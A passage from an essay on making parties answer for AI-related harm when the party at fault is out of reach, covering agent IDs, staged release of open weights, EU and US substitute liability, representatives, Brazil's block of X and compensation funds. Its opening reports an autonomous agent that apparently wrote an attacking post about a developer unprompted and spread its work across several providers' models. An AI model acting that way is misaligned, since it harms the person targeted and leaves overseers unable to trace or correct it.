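Shambaugh had no way to tell whose agent it was. About a week later, someone claiming to be its operator contacted him anonymously. This person said that the agent was an experiment, that they had not told it to write the post, and that it had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had seen everything it did.

GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, requires a human to accept responsibility for every automated account. That rule made someone responsible but did not reveal who. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant for defamation and asked the court to order GitHub and the model providers to hand over their records. That would have been slow and expensive, and if the agent had used only an open-weight model on its owner's computer, no model provider would have had any records.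 California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that does not help until there is a defendant. OpenAI's agents were much easier to deal with after the attack on Hugging Face because it was known whose they were.

Several researchers have proposed identifiers to close this gap. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested that each running copy of an AI system could carry an ID, with information about the system and any incidents it had been involved in. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues described how such IDs could build on the technology that lets people use one account to log in to many websites. A person would prove their identity to a provider they trust, and their agent would receive a signed digital certificate stating whom it acts for and what it may do. A website could check the signature before letting the agent in. In February 2026 the American standards agency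 NIST published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents and asked for comments.

Such an ID would work like a car's number plate, which lets the police trace the owner without showing everyone the owner's name. But people who run open software on their own computers can leave the ID out, so a requirement would depend on websites, banks and email services refusing agents without one. To do that, they would need to tell agents from people. An agent that can pass for a human would not need an ID unless the site also made humans identify themselves, which would end anonymous use for everyone, including dissidents and whistleblowers. Criminals could also steal IDs or pay somebody to register an agent.

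Identifiers would probably have helped Shambaugh. The operator does not seem to have set out to commit a crime, and GitHub could have required an ID before accepting the agent's code. Identifiers would help less against a professional fraudster, who has a strong reason to avoid them.

### Duties at the moment of release

Nobody can withdraw a published model, so a rule can prevent harm from the copies only if it applies before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of access, with developers delaying the release of a model's weights until it passes concrete safety tests. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that a developer first offer the model through a service it controls, and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

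Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, which will cause $500 million of harm if the weights are already public when it appears, or $50 million if the developer can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights at once causes $50 million of harm on average. Waiting six months reduces this to $5 million if controlled use during that time is certain to reveal the flaw. If the public benefits of open weights are worth $60 million a year, waiting costs $30 million and saves $45 million. But if controlled use has only an even chance of revealing the flaw, waiting saves $22.5 million, which is less than it costs. The case for staged release depends on how much a developer can learn from customers who mostly do not try to misuse the model.

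Opponents of restrictions on open models emphasise the benefits that restrictions would delay or prevent. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study it directly, and a small firm can build on it without depending on one supplier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a closed model can concentrate serious risks if outsiders cannot see how people use it, and that an open model can still operate under constraints that others can verify. It also cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk open models from much of the liability for other people's misuse.

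Strict liability would be especially hard on developers of free models, who have no paying customers to cover the cost of the harm. If a developer gives away a model worth $100 million to the public and receives nothing in return, having to pay for even $1 million of expected harm would be a reason not to publish. This deterrent is weaker for a large company that benefits from the release by winning customers for its other products or undercutting a rival.

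Developers in other countries, often beyond the reach of American courts, could also keep publishing model weights. If strict American rules stopped American releases, American users could download foreign models of similar ability, so the rules would mainly change who supplied the models. This objection is weaker when an American developer is clearly ahead, because delaying its release keeps the extra ability from criminals until a foreign developer catches up.

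A rule could therefore apply only to releases that add substantially to the risk from models people can already download. Researchers call this increase *marginal risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach but warns that it is difficult to estimate how releasing a model will change the risk. Small increases can also add up. Suppose a regulator lets each release raise the risk by no more than two points on some scale, measured against the models already available. If ten developers each released a model in turn, they could all obey the rule and together raise the risk by 20 points, with none responsible for more than two.

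## Sanctioning someone within reach instead

When a court has no power over the company at fault, or cannot collect from it, lawmakers sometimes let the court sanction someone else, such as the importer that sold the product, the company's local representative, one of its customers, or the payment firm that handles its money.

An ideal rule that targets a substitute would compensate the victim, give the company at fault a reason to take more care, stop the harm, and treat the substitute fairly. Few rules do all of this. An importer's insurer can pay an injured child in full while the manufacturer keeps selling the same toy in other countries, and blocking a website can end a harm without compensating its victims.

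### The European list of liable sellers

The European Union's product liability directive has an unusually long list of parties that can be held liable when the responsible one is out of reach. The patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin would need that list if the integrator that built her chatbot were in Singapore.

| Who may be liable | When | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always | The integrator in Singapore |
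| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European company that put the chatbot on the EU market, if there was one |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Whoever the integrator appointed |
| Fulfilment service, which stores, packs and sends goods for other firms | There is no importer or representative in the EU | Nobody, because software needs no warehouse |
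| Distributor | The victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor names neither one of them nor its own supplier within a month of being asked | A reseller |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was the seller | Possibly an app store |
| National compensation scheme | Nobody is liable, or those who are cannot pay | Only if her country has one |

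The importer and the representative are liable alongside the manufacturer, so the patient could demand the whole €400,000 from either. She does not have to sue in Singapore first or show that the integrator will refuse to pay. Whoever compensates her can then try to recover the money from the integrator.

Distributors can avoid liability more easily, because they need only name their supplier, and the directive's wording doesn't make clear whether that supplier must be in the EU. According to the preamble, however, distributors are liable if they fail to name a responsible company based in the EU.

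Making importers liable can also put pressure on a foreign manufacturer that no European court reaches. Suppose an importer can buy talking toy robots from two factories. One charges €60, and one in 10,000 of its robots causes a €100,000 injury, which averages €10 per robot. The other charges €65 and has one such accident in 50,000, or €2 per robot. An importer that is not liable buys the €60 robot, while a liable importer compares total costs of €70 and €67 and buys from the safer factory. This works only if the importer can find out the accident rates, because an importer that assumes the two factories are equally safe still buys the cheaper robot.

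Many goods no longer pass through an importer, as consumers increasingly order directly from abroad. About 4.6 billion low-value items entered the EU in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to a European Union paper on online shopping. Postal and parcel services do not count as fulfilment services, so if a factory with no representative in the EU posts a robot straight to a buyer, a platform may be the only possible substitute for the factory. Most platforms make it clear that somebody else is the seller.

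Most AI services reach their users directly. A person who subscribes to a foreign chatbot on the company's website deals with no importer, warehouse or shop. A hospital that buys a chatbot directly and uses it on its own website might not count as an importer, since it does not resell the chatbot. For AI, whether there is someone within reach to sanction therefore often depends on whether the foreign company has a representative.

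### American shops and manufacturers who cannot pay

In the 1960s, American courts began holding every business that sold a defective product strictly liable, including shops that could not have known of the defect. Many states later protected shops with "innocent seller" laws. An older count by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *Navigating the (Safe) Harbor of Innocent Sellers and Sealed Containers*, found at least thirteen. According to another firm, Crowell & Moring (2020), most of these laws withdraw the protection if the seller knew of the defect or influenced the design, or if the victim cannot collect a judgment from the manufacturer.

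States define that last exception differently. In a law review article, Feeney distinguishes states that always protect the seller, states that make an exception when the manufacturer is beyond the court's power, and states that make one when the manufacturer is insolvent. Under the Kansas statute, a seller must show, among other things, that the victim can serve court papers on the manufacturer (Kansas Legislature, 2023). The text of a Kansas bill includes the further condition that a judgment against the manufacturer "would be reasonably certain of being satisfied".

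Suppose a robot made in a foreign factory burns a child, causing $300,000 in losses. Whether the family can collect from the shop that sold it depends on the state and on why they can't collect from the manufacturer.

| State | Court has no power over the manufacturer | Manufacturer is bankrupt | Manufacturer has money abroad but refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Main distributor or seller liable | Shop protected | Shop protected |
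| Iowa | Shop can be liable | Shop can be liable once a court has declared the insolvency | Shop protected |
| Kansas | Shop can be liable | Shop can be liable | Shop can be liable |
| State with absolute protection | Shop protected | Shop protected | Shop protected |

The Colorado rule comes from FindLaw's *§ 13-21-402. Innocent seller* and the Iowa rule from the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues*, an older survey of all fifty states. Idaho's rule is similar to Kansas's, since sellers lose their protection if the victim very probably couldn't enforce a judgment. Missouri releases a shop only if the victim can recover the full amount from another defendant. Shops' lawyers often overlook this condition, according to Missouri Lawyers Weekly's *Missouri’s innocent seller statute* (2022).

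Kansas therefore deals with the enforcement gap more directly than the EU does. If a French manufacturer goes bankrupt, a French shop can name it and owe nothing under the directive, although the victim collects little. A Kansas shop in the same position might have to pay. That is better for the burned child but hard on a small shop whose supplier was solvent when the shop bought the robot. A large chain can require its suppliers to carry insurance, but a corner shop usually has to accept its suppliers' terms.

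These laws also apply only to sellers of products, and American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are sellers and whether chatbots are products. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable to a woman burned by a laptop battery. The battery's Hong Kong seller had not answered her lawsuit. A year later the Texas Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon never owned the goods. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, describes proposals in Illinois that would treat AI as a product and online marketplaces as sellers.

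### Representatives who answer for the company, and those who do not

Several EU laws require a foreign company to appoint a representative inside the EU whom regulators can contact. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, a law firm or consultancy can represent several companies at once, and having a representative does not count as having an office in the EU.

A privacy case shows that such a person may be liable for very little. Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile in an American database that companies use to check clients for links to money laundering or terrorism. The database's owner had appointed LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a British company, as its representative. Rondón sued LexisNexis in London to have the profile erased and to get compensation.

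The High Court threw out the claim in May 2021, according to the Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021). The judge held that the GDPR gives a representative a few duties of its own, such as keeping records and cooperating with the regulator, but does not put it in the company's place. A representative has no control over the data, so it could not have erased Rondón's profile.

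One sentence in the GDPR's preamble supported Rondón, which says that a representative should face "enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the law. The draft EDPB guidelines interpreted this to mean that regulators could fine representatives for a company's breaches. The final version dropped that interpretation and limited representatives' liability to their own duties, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*. The judge preferred the final version. JD Supra reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in early 2022, but no reported ruling has overturned the decision.

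The judge's point about control is a good reason not to order a representative to erase data, but a weaker reason not to make it pay. LexisNexis could have compensated Rondón without touching the database, as an importer pays for a defect it cannot repair. EU lawmakers chose differently in the Digital Services Act, where Article 13 (in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) allows a representative to be held liable when the company breaks the law. The company must also give its representative enough power and money to comply with regulators' decisions. But *Designation of legal representatives*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, notes that a representative can be a single person, who may own very little.

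The AI Act takes a third approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, which covers high-risk systems, the representative must check that the provider has completed its safety paperwork, keep the documents for ten years and give them to regulators on request. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the authorities why. This gives regulators an informant whose business depends on the company it reports on, and they may lose the company's only local contact just when they want to talk to it.

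| Law | Must the representative answer for the company's breach? | What happens if the company breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No, only for its own duties | Regulators can send orders through it |
| Digital Services Act | It can have to | Regulators can act against either |
| AI Act | Not under the Act itself | The representative must resign and report the company |
| Product liability directive | Yes, for injuries from a defective product | Victims can claim the full sum from it |

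The product liability directive goes further than the AI Act. It defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate from a manufacturer to carry out specified tasks, and it treats AI providers as manufacturers. An AI Act representative should therefore be liable to people the AI system injures, even though it is not liable for the provider's breach of the Act. The directive does not specify whether a representative that resigns after the accident remains liable.

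However, the duty to appoint a representative for high-risk systems does not start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. The duty for general-purpose models started in August 2025 but exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. If the patient's chatbot counts as a medical device, a separate EU law already requires its foreign maker to have a representative. Otherwise, she may find nobody on the list within reach until the duty for high-risk systems takes effect.

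Even a liable representative may be unable to pay. Suppose a firm earns €400,000 a year by representing 200 AI companies for €2,000 each. If one client's product causes €5 million of injuries, the firm goes bankrupt and the victims collect only a small part. A cautious representative would inspect its clients, ask for insurance or a deposit, and charge risky ones more, which would give foreign developers a reason to be careful. But the cheapest service would come from a firm that had no assets and didn't check its clients, and the AI Act does not require a representative to carry insurance.

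A company can also refuse to appoint a representative. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the operator of a foreign website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers. It also ordered the operator to appoint a representative by March 2021 or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, according to JD Supra's *Who, Sir?*. If the operator had no money in Europe, these penalties were as hard to collect as the original fine. The AI Act has a stronger remedy. If a provider of a high-risk system still has no representative after regulators raise the problem, they must restrict or ban the system, according to the lawyer Friedl (2025).

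### Brazil blocks X

Brazil used a market ban for this purpose in 2024. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts he linked to disinformation and attacks on democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office in August, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The company owed fines but no longer had a representative in the country who could be held responsible for them.

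Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint a new representative. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, controls through SpaceX. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X, which had about 20 million users in Brazil, and a panel of five justices upheld the order. Anyone who used software to get round the block risked a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day, more than the average Brazilian worker earned in a year.

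In September the banks transferred R$18.35 million from the two companies' accounts to the government. X then blocked the disputed accounts and appointed a representative. By early October it had settled fines of about R$28.6 million ($5 million). Moraes lifted the block on X on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it. By contrast, Ireland has failed for years to collect its largest privacy fines from companies with headquarters in Dublin.

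X paid because Brazil had blocked it and it wanted its Brazilian users back. Clearview AI had no European customers to lose, so it could ignore its European fines. The business ban in the Chinese drywall case also worked because the company wanted access to the market.

The freeze on Starlink's accounts is harder to defend. Moraes treated the two companies as one economic group because Musk controlled both. But Starlink had not published the disputed posts, and Musk was not SpaceX's only shareholder, so investors with no stake in X stood to lose money over its conduct. If courts may always do this, limited liability does not protect anyone who invests alongside a controlling owner of several businesses. A fairer rule would require evidence that the owner had moved money between the companies or was using one to help the other avoid the court's orders.

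The case also provides little evidence about whether the original orders were right. X's supporters saw them as censorship. A block puts pressure on a company whether or not the underlying order is just, so a government could also use one to silence critics. An independent court should therefore be able to review such orders quickly.

### Customers, app stores and payment firms

A regulator can sometimes sanction a foreign company's customers more easily than the company itself. The Dutch regulator banned the use of Clearview's service in the Netherlands and threatened to fine its customers, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). Sweden's privacy regulator had already gone further in February 2021, when it fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

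The police were within easy reach and had chosen to use the service, so sanctioning them was fairer than sanctioning an unsuspecting shop. Such fines can reduce a company's sales, but none of the money goes to the people in its database, and the fines do not affect its customers in other countries.

The AI Act will make this approach more common, because the users of a high-risk system have their own duties. A Spanish bank that uses a foreign program to assess borrowers could be fined even if the program's maker were beyond reach. Deployers, importers, distributors and representatives that break their duties face the same maximum fine as providers of general-purpose models, according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

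Companies that provide a foreign firm with essential services can put even more pressure on it. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported that the site hosted videos of child abuse and rape. Within days Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified users. MrDeepFakes, the site where Anthony Rotondo posted his fake images, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, without a court having to establish who ran it.

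This pressure depends on how many alternatives the foreign company has. Two companies control most mobile app stores and a handful process most card payments, but thousands rent out servers. In 2022 the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, which soon came back with the help of other firms. App stores could cut off DeepSeek's app in Italy but not the downloaded model, and payment firms have no influence over a model that earns nothing.

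Like Ofcom in Britain, Ireland's media regulator can ask a court to make internet providers block a service, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. Going to court takes longer than a decision by Visa, but the service can defend itself before the judge. If a payment company drops a lawful business by mistake, the business may have no appeal and no other way to accept cards.

### Compensation funds

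None of these measures helps a victim when no suitable substitute exists or the substitute is bankrupt, but a fund can pay instead. Under the product liability directive, a national fund should preferably not use public money, though the preamble leaves the choice of funding to each country. EU law has long required every country to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, but there is no such requirement for AI.

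*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares international schemes that might serve as models for AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a programme for poorer countries compensated people with serious vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. They could apply to one office even if they lived in a war zone or a country with weak courts. Manufacturers could supply vaccines quickly with less fear of lawsuits in dozens of countries.

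A levy of ten cents on each dose paid for the programme, and people who accepted compensation gave up the right to sue. The maximum payment was twelve times the country's income per person, so a family in a country with an average income of $1,500 could receive up to $18,000 for a death. Claiming compensation was quicker and simpler than suing, but the payment for the same injury was much smaller in a poor country than in a richer one.

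A fund can also pay few of its claimants. By mid-2025, a separate American programme for injuries from emergency vaccines and treatments had received about 14,000 Covid-19 claims and paid only about 40. Claimants must provide strong medical evidence of a direct causal link. An AI fund that required people to prove exactly how a model had harmed them could pay similarly few claims.

Tran's main objection is political. Vaccines protect the public, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit, so a tax-funded scheme could leave shareholders with the gains and the public with the losses. The scheme might also encourage countries to compete by weakening their safety rules. Tran finds the case for public money stronger when a government helped create the risk, for instance by deploying the system itself.

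Tran's financial example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis. Governments cooperate through it because a sudden crash threatens all of them at once, and Tran suggests that an AI-driven attack on essential infrastructure could create similar pressure to cooperate. The comparison is useful for emergency coordination but weak for compensation, because the IMF makes loans to governments, while a family injured in such an attack would need money it didn't have to repay.

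Environmental damage is a less hopeful comparison because it builds up slowly, affects many countries and has many causes, so governments and companies tend to leave one another to deal with it. Tran expects the same of AI harms such as persistent bias or the gradual loss of reliable information. A fund could not easily compensate for these harms, because nobody could say whom to pay or how much.

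Unlike most environmental harms, oil spills from tankers have an identifiable date, place and source. Under international conventions, a ship's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Above that limit, compensation comes from a fund financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the conventions made about €171.5 million available to victims, but Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion.

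The oil fund raises money from companies with docks and refineries in its member countries, so it does not need to reach a shipowner in Panama. An AI fund could likewise charge businesses that buy access to models, which would reach foreign developers indirectly. Drawing on the nuclear conventions, Tran identifies a drawback to charging one type of company for everything. Reactor operators are large and can carry insurance, but many companies that build products on AI models are small and could not bear the cost.

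The options differ most in whether they pay victims or stop the harm:

| Device | Pays the victim | Deters the company at fault | Stops the harm | Fair to the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer liability | If the importer can pay | Yes, if importers can compare safety | Only if importers stop buying | Usually, since the importer chose the product |
| Shop liability when the manufacturer cannot pay | Yes, up to the shop's means | A little | No | Hard on small shops |
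| Representative liability | Only with insurance or assets | If representatives check their clients | No | Only if the fee covers the risk |
| Fines on customers | No | Through lost sales | Within the country | Yes, after a clear warning |
| Blocking or cutting off payments | No | If the market is valuable | Partly, as some users evade it | Can punish users |
| Freezing a related company's accounts | No, if the money goes to fines | Strongly | Only if the company gives in | Doubtful |
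| Compensation fund | Yes, up to its limit | Hardly, with a flat levy | No | Depends on who pays the levy |

Countries could combine a fund with a market ban. The fund could pay the patient her €400,000 at once, and the regulator could keep the integrator out of the market until it had repaid the fund. The patient would not have to wait while the integrator decided whether the market was worth the money.

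### Innocent substitutes, small markets and blocked users

Critics object that these rules make innocent people pay. The objection is weaker for compensation, since a duty to pay need not imply blame. An importer also earns money from the product, can choose a different supplier and can insure itself. The objection is weaker still for a company that presents itself as the manufacturer, but much stronger for a representative who earns a small fixed fee and has no say over how the product works.

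Unlike making a substitute pay for a company's wrong, jailing one implies blame. A representative in Brazil who had no power over X's servers could not have blocked the accounts, however much she feared arrest. Lawmakers can reasonably ask a substitute to pay, or punish it for breaking its own duties, but they should not jail a substitute for a decision somebody else made abroad.

Small countries have less to bargain with. Suppose it would cost a developer $30 million to make its model safer, and each of ten countries is worth $5 million to it. If one country demands the change, the developer leaves. If all ten demand it together, leaving would lose the developer $50 million, so it complies. A regional bloc could make such a demand, but each government would be tempted to let the developer back in once its own voters complained.

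A country's influence over a company depends on both the size of the country's market and how much business the company would lose by withdrawing a feature to comply. In 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada because it could do so and keep most of its Canadian business.

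Blocking also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted a post by the president. A West African regional court later ruled that the block had violated freedom of expression. Blocks can cut off the wrong service. In October 2024, Italy's automatic system for blocking pirated sports broadcasts blocked Google Drive for several hours.

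Regulators can limit the damage by stopping new sales first and giving existing customers time to switch. That would suit a hospital whose chatbot gives mostly good advice, though the dangerous advice would continue for longer. The threat of a block also becomes weaker as people depend more on the system. A regulator can credibly threaten to block a chatbot that people use for entertainment, but a company whose model runs a country's hospital records may doubt that anyone would switch it off.
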